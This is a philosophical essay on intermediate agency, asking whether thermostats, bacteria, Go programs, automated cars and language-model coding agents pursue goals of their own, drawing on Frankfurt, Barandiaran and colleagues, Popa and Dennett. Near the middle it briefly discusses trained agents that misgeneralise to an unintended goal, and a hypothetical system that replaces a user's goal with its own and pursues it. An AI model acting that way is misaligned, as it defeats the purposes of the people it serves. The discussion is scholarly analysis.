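# Intermediate Agency: When Systems That Pursue Goals in Limited Domains Count as Agents

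## What an intermediate agent would be

An agent is a system that does things in pursuit of goals, rather than one in which things merely happen. A healthy adult human is the undisputed case. She forms plans, acts for reasons, can usually state those reasons and answers to other people for what she does. It is harder to say whether a bacterium swimming towards food, a computer program winning at Go or an automated car taking its passenger home is an agent. Each seems to pursue a goal, but none has all the capacities of an adult human. Intermediate agency is agency that meets some but not all of the conditions an adult human meets, because capacities are missing or work only in a limited domain. A domain is the range of situations and tasks in which a system can pursue its goals, such as playing Go or driving in traffic.

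Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, explains why it is hard to say whether machines are agents. Philosophy offers a narrow notion of agency, which admits no machine, and a broad one, which admits nearly all of them. Neither notion distinguishes a robot vacuum cleaner, which cleans the floor but cannot talk, learn a new kind of task or do much else, from machines that can do such things.

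### Too narrow and too broad

The narrow notion goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who both held that an action must be intentional under some description. Suppose someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar she knew nothing about. Alerting him is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Anscombe and Davidson also held that acting intentionally means acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls these two claims the standard conception of action and distinguishes them from the standard theory of action, a causal theory that grew out of Davidson's work and that Anscombe did not share.

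On the standard theory, a piece of behaviour is an action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, illustrates Davidson's version with a person flipping a switch. She wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it, and the onset of the desire or the belief sets off the movement. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hand slackens. His mental states cause the man to fall, but his letting go is not an action.

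Longin argues that machines fail this test because they have no beliefs or desires of the required kind. An agent in the narrow sense needs states that are about the world without someone else giving them their meaning. A map represents a city only because a mapmaker gave the marks their meaning, and Longin thinks the same is true of the symbols that a basic interactive robot produces. Longin finds no states that meet this requirement in systems that follow hand-written rules, systems that learn from data, or hybrids of the two.

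Longin takes the broad notion from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, which sets three conditions for minimal agency, the least that suffices for being an agent at all. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of changes in how it interacts with them, and regulate that interaction by some norm or goal. Longin holds that every AI system meets these conditions because it has a boundary in its hardware or software, it uses computing resources to affect its environment, and its programmers gave it something to minimise, maximise or carry out.

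Both halves of the dilemma have gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard theory requires a certain functional organisation, in which the right states cause the right movements. A machine is excluded only by Longin's further premise that states put in by designers do not count. Daniel Dennett would reject that premise, since he thinks it appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well. On the broad half, Longin reports that the third condition requires norms the system itself generates, but then counts machines as meeting it because of goals that programmers wrote. Barandiaran and his co-authors drew the opposite conclusion from their own conditions. They required an agent to maintain itself by metabolism, and so denied that existing machines have even minimal agency.

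So each notion can admit or exclude machines, depending on how one reads it. The complaint still holds, because each of these readings admits or excludes machines as a group.

Whether that is a defect depends on whether the vacuum cleaner and the cleverer machine differ in agency. Longin appeals to intuition here, but intuitions about agency are unreliable. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, recalls a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people readily saw agency in moving flat geometric figures. Nor does every gain in ability increase agency, since a faster car is no more of an agent than a slow one. Anyone who wants a middle category has to say which abilities count towards it and why.

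### Doing and happening

The underlying question is how what an agent does differs from what merely happens to it, which Harry Frankfurt called the problem of action in a 1978 paper. Raising a hand to greet a friend is an action, but if the hand rises because an experimenter has applied a magnetic pulse to the brain, the movement is not an action.

Frankfurt's answer depends on how a movement is controlled while it is under way, not on how it began. He calls behaviour purposive when something is ready to correct it against interference, and when the explanation of the corrections is not simply the explanation of the disturbance. Purposive behaviour is an action when the agent guides it, even if no correction ever occurs. Di Nucci quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver who lets his car coast downhill and, satisfied with its speed and direction, never intervenes. The driver still guides the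 car because he is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so. In another of Frankfurt's examples, which Carter also discusses, the pupil of a person's eye widens as the light fades. This is purposive, but it is not an action because the person does not guide it.

Frankfurt thought that this contrast reaches well beyond humans. A spider crossing a table moves its legs, and something else may move them for it. The lecture slides *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* lay out the reasoning in steps:

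1. Spiders' lives contain a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
2. The contrast in human lives is the same one.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intention cannot be what explains the contrast, in spiders or in humans.

A defender of the standard theory can challenge the second step by granting that spiders act but denying that they act in the sense in which people do. The theory then describes intentional agency as one central kind and leaves room for simpler kinds. If Frankfurt is right, the spider is an agent without qualification, and humans have further faculties. If the defender is right, the spider has a lesser kind of agency, and "intermediate" could name a real position in an ordering of kinds of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives such an ordering, with at least four levels: unconscious or involuntary behaviour, purposeful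 activity like the spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious humans.

It is harder to identify what does the guiding in a machine than in a human. We can say that the pupil's reflex does the guiding, and not the person, because we can distinguish the person from the reflex. A thermostat also has a mechanism that makes corrections, but is there anything else in it that could do the guiding?

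Wong therefore splits the question in two. The problem of action is to determine which of a system's behaviours are exercises of its agency. The problem of agenthood is to determine whether the system can act at all, and it comes first because a system that cannot act has no actions to identify. Philosophers mostly skipped it because they were writing about healthy adults. It is easy to draw something like Frankfurt's line in a machine, for instance between an output that results from learning and one that results from a circuit glitch, but Wong warns that doing so does not show that the machine is active in any substantial way. We can likewise distinguish a clock's keeping time from its stopping because of rust without concluding that the clock acts when it keeps time.

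Tyler Burge, whose work on primitive agency Wong discusses, offers one way to fill the gap. He counts behaviour as action when the whole organism produces it through central capacities that coordinate its parts, so the guidance belongs to the whole. He thinks even some single-celled organisms act in this sense. His proposal concerns organisms, and whether a machine has a "whole" in the relevant sense is again open.

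Being an agent is also different from being a moral agent, which is an agent whom others can properly hold morally responsible for what it does. The spider acts, if Frankfurt is right, but no one reproaches it. A toddler who throws a cup acts too. The two notions are easy to confuse because actions are, as Ferrero puts it in *Action*, "the primary targets of accountability and moral evaluation". Longin comes close to confusing them in writing that artificial systems, if they counted as agents, could be moral agents and bear responsibility, but the claim is only that this is possible. Only agents can be moral agents, but showing that a system is an agent leaves open whether it is morally responsible.

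### Three ways of falling short

"Intermediate agency" is not a settled technical term. Barandiaran and his co-authors write of minimal agency, and Burge of primitive agency. Longin prefers a gradual notion, with levels of partial agency between the broad and narrow notions. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who has written on automated cars, speaks of domain-specific agency. These labels do not distinguish three ways a system can fall short. It can lack a capacity altogether, have it only within a limited domain, or exercise it only for someone else or under someone else's authority.

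A wolf lacks some capacities that persons have, though its activity covers everything that matters in its life and nobody gives it orders. It cannot state a reason for what it does, and it presumably never asks itself whether it wants to be moved by its hunger. In an earlier paper, from 1971, Frankfurt held that this kind of reflection on one's own motives separates persons from other agents. Davidson would have gone further and denied that the wolf has beliefs and desires, because he thought that having them requires language.

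A system with a narrow domain but no missing capacities is easier to find among groups than in nature. One example would be a fishing cooperative that its members founded to manage a single lake. It debates, adopts plans, records its reasons and pays damages when it breaks a contract. No outsider instructs it. Yet it has no goals or procedures for anything except the fish in that lake. Some philosophers will object that these capacities belong to the members, and that the cooperative is nothing more than its members. The example therefore works only if groups can be agents at all, but it still shows that whether a system has a capacity is a separate question from how widely it can use that capacity.

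A lawyer acting on a client's instructions could turn her mind to almost anything, but in this case she pursues the client's goal and stops when the client tells her to. This does not seem to make her less of an agent. Wong relies on the same idea in replying to those who call machine agency parasitic on human agency. The information-systems researcher Pär Ågerfalk describes digital agency as the capability of machines to act autonomously on behalf of people and organisations, and Wong answers that a machine acting on someone's behalf still acts.

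The reply is fair but incomplete. The lawyer took on the client's goal for reasons of her own, and she can resign. A machine, by contrast, may have a derived goal, one it has only because a designer or user gave it, and no other goals to weigh against it. It is therefore useful to distinguish working under supervision from having only derived goals, even though most machines now in use do both.

A system can improve on one shortfall without improving on the others. An engineer can widen the range of tasks it handles without giving it the ability to reflect on its goals, and letting it run unsupervised does not expand its domain.

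### The standard cases

Seven cases differ enough among themselves to put any criterion of agency to work.

- A thermostat opens or closes a circuit as the temperature changes, and so keeps a room close to the temperature that someone chose.
- The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a simple robot that looks for objects of one shape and puts them in a bucket.
- A Go program selects moves that improve its chances of winning, and can pursue no goal off the board.
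- An automated car steers and brakes its way through traffic to a destination that a passenger picked, in many designs with a human who can take over.
- A bacterium swims towards nutrients and keeps itself alive by its own metabolism, without a nervous system.
- A corporation reaches decisions through procedures that organise the acts of many people, and it can own property and break contracts in its own name.
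- A coding agent built on a language model, a program trained to predict text, takes a request in ordinary words, writes and runs code, reads the error messages and tries again.

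## Feedback, self-maintenance and whose goal is pursued

A thermostat is the simplest of these seven systems, and an influential definition of purpose fits it well. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that a system pursues a goal when feedback from the goal corrects its behaviour. Pickering traces their essay in *The Birth of Cybernetics* to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

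### Behaviour corrected by its errors

Rosenblueth and colleagues examine what an object does to its surroundings and how that depends on what its surroundings do to it. They leave its inner structure aside so that the same terms apply to machines and animals. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event.

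"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but denies that its definition makes every machine purposeful. A roulette wheel exists to produce random results. A clock serves its owner's purpose but does not move towards a final state. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target is different because it has negative feedback. Its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next, and signals from the goal hold back any output that would overshoot.

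Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C, and it switches the heating on when the room is more than half a degree too cold and off when it is more than half a degree too warm. The thermometer reads 19.2. The error is the set point minus the reading, 0.8 degrees, so the circuit closes and the boiler starts. The room warms to 20.6, where the error is −0.6, and the circuit opens. Someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 19.4. The error is now 0.6, and the heating comes on again. The thermostat responds only to the error and has no information about the window, so it can cope with open windows, visitors and cold nights in the same way.

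A correction can also be too strong. Suppose a machine follows a light by turning, at each step, by k times its error e. The next error is e − ke, or (1 − k)e. If k is 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, 2 and 1. If k is 2.5, the same error becomes −12, then 18, then −27, and the machine swings wider each time until it loses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this kind of failure to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control such feedback.

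Some purposeful behaviour is too fast for correction. A frog's strike reaches the fly before any new signal from the eye could alter it, so the strike must rely on signals received before it began. When behaviour can be corrected, the correction may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that humans might differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can reach, so their account already allows for degrees.

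Later writers on goal-directed systems look for two features, persistence and plasticity. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, defines persistence as reaching a goal by keeping to a course despite disturbances, and plasticity as reaching it by changing course. Both concern what would have happened in other circumstances. A cheetah that turned right after a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had. Fulda also cites an experiment on *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled organism that has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order. An ordinary thermostat has persistence but almost no plasticity, because it keeps closing the same circuit even if the boiler breaks down. An automated car has more plasticity, because it can take another road if it finds one closed.

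### The ball in the bowl and the empty mousehole

A ball released on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom and rolls back if pushed away. It seems to meet the definition, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. For a small displacement x in a round bowl of radius R, gravity pulls a ball of mass m back with a force of about mgx/R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If x is treated as the error and mg/R as a constant, this is also the equation of a controller whose correction is proportional to its error. So we cannot tell from the equation alone whether the ball or the controller is pursuing a goal.

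Rosenblueth and colleagues can answer that the ball is passive, since gravity supplies the energy. But they class a bird's soaring flight as passive for the same reason, and a bird that tilts its wings to ride the wind to its nest pursues a goal as much as one that flaps there.

A better answer is that a thermostat, unlike the ball in the bowl, has separate parts for measuring the error and acting on it. If someone cuts the wire between them, the thermometer still registers the temperature and the boiler still burns, but the heating no longer depends on how warm the room is. The ball has no such connection to cut, because its position and gravity together determine the force on it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a similar condition, requiring the variables in a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. This condition excludes the ball but still counts the bird as goal-directed.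 Applying it requires examining the system's internal workings, which the 1943 method ruled out.

One could appeal to plasticity instead. A ridge across the bowl would stop the ball, whereas a thirsty dog walks round a fence to reach water. But strictly requiring plasticity excludes the thermostat as well as the ball.

Richard Taylor, in 1950, and Israel Scheffler, in 1959, raised a different difficulty. People and animals can pursue things that do not exist or are not there, and such things send no signals. A person can spend years looking for the fountain of youth, and Scheffler's cat crouches in front of a mousehole with no mouse in it. The definition also cannot be used to identify the cat's goal as a mouse rather than a bowl of cream, since she gets no signals from either.

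Rosenblueth and Wiener defended their approach against Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), but the 1943 essay already contains the most promising repair. Near its end, the essay describes the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". On this reading, the signals need not come from the goal. A thermostat set to 30 °C in a house that the boiler can heat only to 22 °C still works towards 30 °C, because it compares a reading with a setting and needs no signal from a room at 30 °C. The repair requires something in the system to hold the standard of comparison, and specifying a mouse takes much more than the dial setting that specifies a temperature.

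*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) offers an account of goal-directedness that doesn't require a goal-object. According to its field theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that directs it, and sunflowers are the standard example. The sunflower needs only the light around it now. The theory works less well for the cat, unless a lingering smell of mice counts as a field. It also treats agents as only a subset of goal-directed systems, since being directed towards a goal is different from directing oneself.

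Even with these repairs, feedback explains only how a system reaches a goal. It makes no difference to the thermostat whether the room stays warm. Many philosophers of biology think feedback is not enough, because an agent must also have something at stake in what it does.

### Systems that keep themselves going

Longin took the broad notion from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). The paper first describes an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. Few would dispute this description, but the paper argues that each part of it demands more than it seems to.

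They call the first condition individuality, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help. A table, pen and lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's unity also depended on an observer, that observer's unity would depend on another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds and repairs its own membrane.

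The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the active source of its dealings with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring this by the energy that the system spends, but gliding birds spend very little. They also considered measures of statistical influence. Here the trouble is that a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it interact with the air and with gravity in nearly the same way, except for a split second at the start. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction. If S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions under which the two affect each other, then:

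- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, since each changes in a way that depends on both. The third applies only during some interval T, when the agent's own state alters some of the conditions, p. When the diver pushes off, she replaces the conditions of standing on rock with those of free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often decides what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

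Normativity, the third condition, is that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that the system itself generates. Planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from her own body, but it answers to no goal of hers. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases, and only the last meets all three:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? |
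|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming by metabolism-dependent chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals. The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, the filaments on its surface. When they turn one way it runs roughly straight, and when they turn the other way it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away, and it drifts towards higher concentrations. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the cell registers only a series of stronger and weaker intensities and has no access to its own movement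 through space.

A bacterium that swims toward sugar passes the test of individuality because its metabolism produces the cell and its boundary. It passes the test of asymmetry because it changes how its flagella rotate, which affects what it meets next. It passes the test of normativity because the sugar feeds the same metabolism that builds the flagella, and without food the cell eventually falls apart. Finding food is therefore a success for the cell, whether or not anyone is watching.

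Metabolism is the clearest example of what they have in mind, but it would be too strong to say that they require it. Their general definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that none would last long alone. The network is an agent if it adjusts its dealings with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of those processes. Habits, patterns of brain activity and social organisations might all qualify. A corporation's sales pay its staff, and the staff make what it sells, so it has a better claim to be an agent on this definition than a Go program does. (David Abel and colleagues have since reused similar conditions in a formal argument about agency.)

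Even the bacterium is a less clear case than the table suggests. In the 1960s Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Its swimming machinery responds to them just as it does to sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent must regulate its behaviour as a whole system, not through a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest. They leave open how to treat adaptive mechanisms that work independently of the rest of the organism, such as reflexes, and some bacterial behaviour may be of this kind.

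In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) counts behaviour as action only if it issues from the central capacities of the whole organism, which raises a similar question about what counts as central. In a dog, the obvious candidate is the nervous system. A bacterium has neither a nervous system nor a cell nucleus, so "central" must refer to how its activities are coordinated, and we then need to know how much coordination is enough. If a few proteins linking the receptors to the flagella control the swimming on their own, it looks like the widening of a pupil, which is not an action. The cell does combine signals from several chemicals before it changes direction, which counts in Burge's favour.

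Fulda (2017) argues in *Natural Agency* that the dispute about bacteria rests on a mistaken assumption, which he associates with Descartes, that agency requires cognition. Anyone who accepts it must say either that bacteria are automata or that they think. Fulda thinks bacteria are too adaptive to be automata but lack a cognitive agent's open-ended responsiveness to rational norms. He defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that an environment offers a creature, and he holds that it comes in degrees. On this account, bacteria are agents even though they lack some human capacities, such as thought.

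It is unclear where Fulda's continuum ends. In the more recent *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, he finds agency in white blood cells that chase bacteria and in DNA repair. He even includes protein folding, which he describes as selecting among energetically favourable structures. A protein settling into a low-energy shape is uncomfortably similar to a ball settling in a bowl. Some critics reject the whole approach because, they say, natural selection explains why organisms behave as if they had goals, and calling an organism an agent adds nothing testable.

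Fulda replies that goals support predictions of their own. If the goal had required a different movement, the organism would have made that movement, and an experimenter can test this by changing the circumstances. Explaining behaviour by its goal complements explaining it by its mechanism. He criticises self-maintenance theories for describing the physical organisation behind agency without using the goal to explain anything, and he wants to combine them with a theory of how agents behave.

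### Who the goal belongs to

The requirement that an agent generate its own norms leads to an objection to artificial agents. The objection is that a machine has only derived goals, so it achieves things only by someone else's standard and is not an agent, however well it corrects its errors. Barandiaran and colleagues draw this conclusion about any system that merely optimises a function fixed from outside.

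Longin counts machines as meeting the third condition because they have goals, but the condition concerns where the goals come from. For individuality, he argues that a program must distinguish itself from its environment in order to interact with it, but a thermostat interacts with a room without making that distinction. To show asymmetry, he uses energy and statistical influence, the two measures that Barandiaran and colleagues had rejected. His conclusion about asymmetry is still probably right, since an automated car that brakes changes how it interacts with the traffic. On a strict reading, today's machines plausibly meet only the asymmetry condition.

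Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, takes a milder view. She grants that some AI systems have minimal agency, but holds that the goals they pursue belong to people and are part of what makes the systems' behaviour agency. One of her examples is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed and decide when to suggest a helpline. When the evidence is unclear, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. This is the better mistake because the designers want people to seek help, not because of anything in the program's calculations.

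Popa accepts that a system may set its own goals, but she regards these as sub-goals that serve the purpose its designers chose. She thinks the same would be true of artificial organisms that could reproduce, because researchers would have given them that ability to avoid building each generation from scratch. Her disagreement with Barandiaran and colleagues is partly verbal. She relies on their opening description, in which an agent acts according to some goal or norm, and not on their later requirement that the agent generate the norm. Her own interest is in the separate question of who is responsible for what such systems do.

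Popa's argument shows that we often need to know what people wanted to explain why a machine has its goal. It is less clear that this makes the goal theirs rather than the machine's. Parents can give a child an ambition to play the piano, and it may still become the child's own. Popa could answer that the child can question the ambition and give it up. But a wolf cannot question its hunger, and we don't conclude from this that it hunts on someone else's behalf.

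Evolution poses a similar problem, because a bacterium inherits its tendency to pursue sugar from ancestors shaped by natural selection. If a goal is derivative whenever something outside the system put it there, then organisms have derivative goals too. Popa answers that natural selection only resembles design. Unlike a designer, selection has no purposes, so the bacterium's goal cannot belong to anyone else. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the goal's history doesn't matter, because sugar keeps the cell going now and would do so even if the cell had come together by chance.

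The two answers conflict when an organism has both a designer and a metabolism. Suppose bioengineers build a cell that lives on spilled oil. The cell's goal of finding oil is its own by the test of self-maintenance, but belongs to the engineers on Popa's view. The example of sheepdogs suggests that Popa is wrong. Breeders selected sheepdogs for their urge to herd to serve human ends, yet the dogs themselves want to herd. A designer's purpose does not by itself prevent the thing designed from having its own goal.

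Self-maintenance also has difficult cases. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. Spawning is the goal they pursue hardest, yet it does nothing to maintain them, and evolution explains it far better than their own survival does. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that norms can rest on habits or culture instead of biological survival. This may account for a hunger striker, but it hardly applies to salmon.

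A robot vacuum cleaner raises the opposite worry. Its battery drives its wheels, the wheels take it to the charging dock, and the dock refills the battery. Taken literally, this is a small network of processes that keep one another going. One reply is that a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery stays intact until someone charges it, while a starved cell decays. That is a difference of degree, and a machine that had to find its own fuel and replace its own parts would narrow it. Another reply is that the robot's norm comes from outside, because a programmer fixed the battery level at which it turns back. This is less convincing, since much of the bacterium's machinery is just as fixed.

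Learning raises another problem for the objection. A Go program that learns by playing against itself may come to sacrifice stones in one corner for influence elsewhere, although its builders gave it only the rules and a reward for winning. Popa's remark about sub-goals covers this case, because the program stops sacrificing stones when doing so no longer helps it win. But the remark does not cover a program that learned to solve mazes with the exit always in the top right-hand corner, and still heads for that corner after someone moves the exit. Nobody wanted the program to go to the corner, and going there does not serve anyone's purpose. Researchers have trained game-playing agents with faults of this kind.

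The maze program goes round obstacles to reach the corner, so by the criteria of persistence and plasticity the corner is its goal. Popa can still call this a malfunction, and by the designers' standard it is one. Fred Dretske argued that learning can make a goal a system's own in a way that wiring cannot, and cases like the maze program make this view tempting. The self-maintenance version of the objection still stands, since reaching the corner does nothing to keep the program in existence.

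Some recent writers claim much more for artificial systems. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) says that "agentic AI" has a "synthetic teleology", an engineered capacity to generate and regulate goals through continual self-evaluation. Its examples include AutoGPT and Reflexion, programs that use language models to plan a task, criticise their own output and revise the plan. It even describes such loops as autopoietic, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced for living systems that continually produce themselves.

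The examples support a weaker claim. A program that rewrites its list of steps after an error is usually revising the means to an end that a user set, as Popa's account predicts. Better evidence against her account would be a system that replaced the user's goal with another and kept pursuing the new one around obstacles and in changed conditions. Such a system would still not be autopoietic, because its hardware and trained model would remain intact after a failed task, whereas a bacterium that keeps failing to find food loses the machinery it searches with.

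## Attributing agency because it predicts: the intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought we could settle whether a system has goals by asking whether assuming that it has them lets us predict what it does. We don't need to ask what the system is made of, whether it maintains itself or who gave it the goals. The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes this strategy and two others from the point of view of someone playing chess against a computer.

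### Predicting one move

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts an object's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. We take it when we say that a branch will break under the snow, or that a computer won't start because it isn't plugged in. In principle, we could also predict the computer's next chess move this way, but nobody could finish the calculation.

Someone taking the design stance ignores an object's physical details and assumes it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move by working through its program by hand. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

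That leaves the intentional stance. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out its steps, which are easy to follow on a single move. Suppose a woman playing White leaves a knight where the program's rook can take it, but one of her pawns protects the knight. She reasons as follows:

1. She decides to treat the program as a rational player.
2. She works out what it ought to believe. It receives the whole position as input, so it knows where the pieces are and that the pawn protects the knight.
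3. She works out what it ought to want. It wants checkmate and, as a means to that, it wants to win pieces and not lose them. Players usually count a rook as five points and a knight as three.
4. She predicts that it will do what serves those desires, given those beliefs. Taking the knight would gain three points and then cost five, so unless there is some further benefit, the program will leave the knight alone.

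She can go through the other moves the same way. Dennett estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen legal moves have any merit. If there are 36 legal moves and the program plays one of the best six, guessing among those six raises her chance of being right from one in 36 to one in six.

The program may take the knight anyway, perhaps because it has found a checkmate that its opponent missed, or because its programmers set the value of a knight too high. Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our view of what the person knew or wanted, and only later doubt that the person is rational. The same order makes sense for the program. If it keeps making moves that serve no goal, its opponent does better to go back to the design stance, and if the screen goes blank, she needs the physical stance.

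As a game-playing program improves, its individual moves become harder to predict, because its opponent can no longer work out what the best move is. A beginner at Go can predict hardly any of a strong Go program's moves. But by treating the program as an agent trying to win, she can still predict that it will win, and she has no other practical way to reach that prediction.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that such attributions help us predict the computer, and that it makes no difference to the calculation whether we call what we attribute "beliefs" or something else. By 1981 he made the stronger claim that having beliefs and desires is simply being an intentional system, one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. He did not specify how reliable or how voluminous the predictions must be, so a system could satisfy the criterion to a greater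 or lesser extent. Predictions of its behaviour could also be reliable without being numerous or varied.

### From the lectern to the enriched thermostat

Dennett tests his criterion on the lectern in the room where he is speaking. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay still, as the lectern does. Dennett rejects the attribution because it gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we picked the belief and desire to fit.

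Attributing a desire is more useful for predicting what a thermostat will do than what a lectern will do. Someone who knows only that the thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 °C can predict that the heating will come on if she opens a window in January. The attributed desire stays the same as the circumstances change. If someone pushes the lectern into a corner, it stays there, and we can explain this by a desire only if we give the lectern a new one.

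Still, the thermostat has a weak claim to beliefs and desires. Dennett jokingly grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but it has no concept of a room or a boiler. Without any internal change, the same device could regulate the water in a tank if connected to a float and a pump, or the speed of a train if connected to a speedometer and a throttle. The state we called a belief about the temperature could therefore just as well be a belief about water.

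Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. He gives it some knowledge of geography, so that it can infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose fuel for the boiler, buy that fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

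Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything but heating a room. When it had only a thermometer, we could interpret its states as being about any quantity that rises when the output is on. Now that it has an eye, its images of shivering people must also be about something that varies with that quantity in the right way, and a water tank contains nothing suitable. We can treat the internal states as a set of formulas and ask which situations would make them true. Adding connections reduces the number of such situations. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, though Dennett thinks that others always remain possible in principle.

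The connections also work in the other direction. A simple thermostat moved from a room to a tank works as before, but a richly connected device detects the change and enters a state that suits its new surroundings. Dennett thinks this close fit in both directions is what we mean when we say that an organism represents its environment. He finds "no magic moment" between the thermostat and us at which representation begins. Even our beliefs are not completely tied to one world. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid people there call water has a different chemical composition. A person carried there overnight would not notice the difference.

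Even a complex system can have states that could be about several different things if it is confined to one domain. A Go program receives information about whether each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white. The rules give this information so much structure that the program's states could not be about the water in a tank. But they would fit any other contest with the same structure, such as a war over territory fought by exactly the rules of Go. The program may distinguish millions of positions without having any state that is about stones rather than soldiers, because its complexity is almost all internal and it has hardly more connections to the world than a thermostat.

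An automated car has cameras, a steering system and brakes, which would all work together in few places other than roads. Engineers test driving software in simulators, but a simulator could put the software in the same states as a real road only by copying real traffic in great detail, much as Putnam's planet has to copy Earth. So the car's states specify far more about its surroundings than the Go program's do. *E. coli* swims towards sugar and also towards some chemicals it cannot use. We can say that it wants food and makes mistakes, or that it wants whatever its receptors detect, and its swimming fits both descriptions equally well.

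On Dennett's account, then, a narrow system can have goals, but what those goals are about is less definite. He called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" for a related reason, because unlike any person or animal, it is a machine for playing chess. Widening a system's domain gives us more to predict, but it can make the system's goals more definite only if it also connects the system to the world in new ways. A Go program that also learned chess and draughts would play more games but come no closer to having beliefs about wooden pieces.

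### Does lightning want anything?

Many readers have thought that this makes it far too easy for something to count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett applies the strategy to clams, which he describes as keeping their shells closed until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed, and to apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that it is spring. An electrician told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground, and that giving it a more obvious path could protect a water pump.

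Dennett refuses to divide these cases into systems that really have beliefs and systems that we only find it useful to treat as if they did. He thinks we could never finish sorting them, or could finish only by decree. But his own criterion lets him rank them. The electrician's remark yields one kind of prediction about lightning, whereas the intentional stance yields a great many about a dog, in situations nobody has seen before.

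*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a further requirement, called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations. If no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, the explanation "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" unifies facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. The intentional description then gives us a kind of understanding that we can't get from the mechanism.

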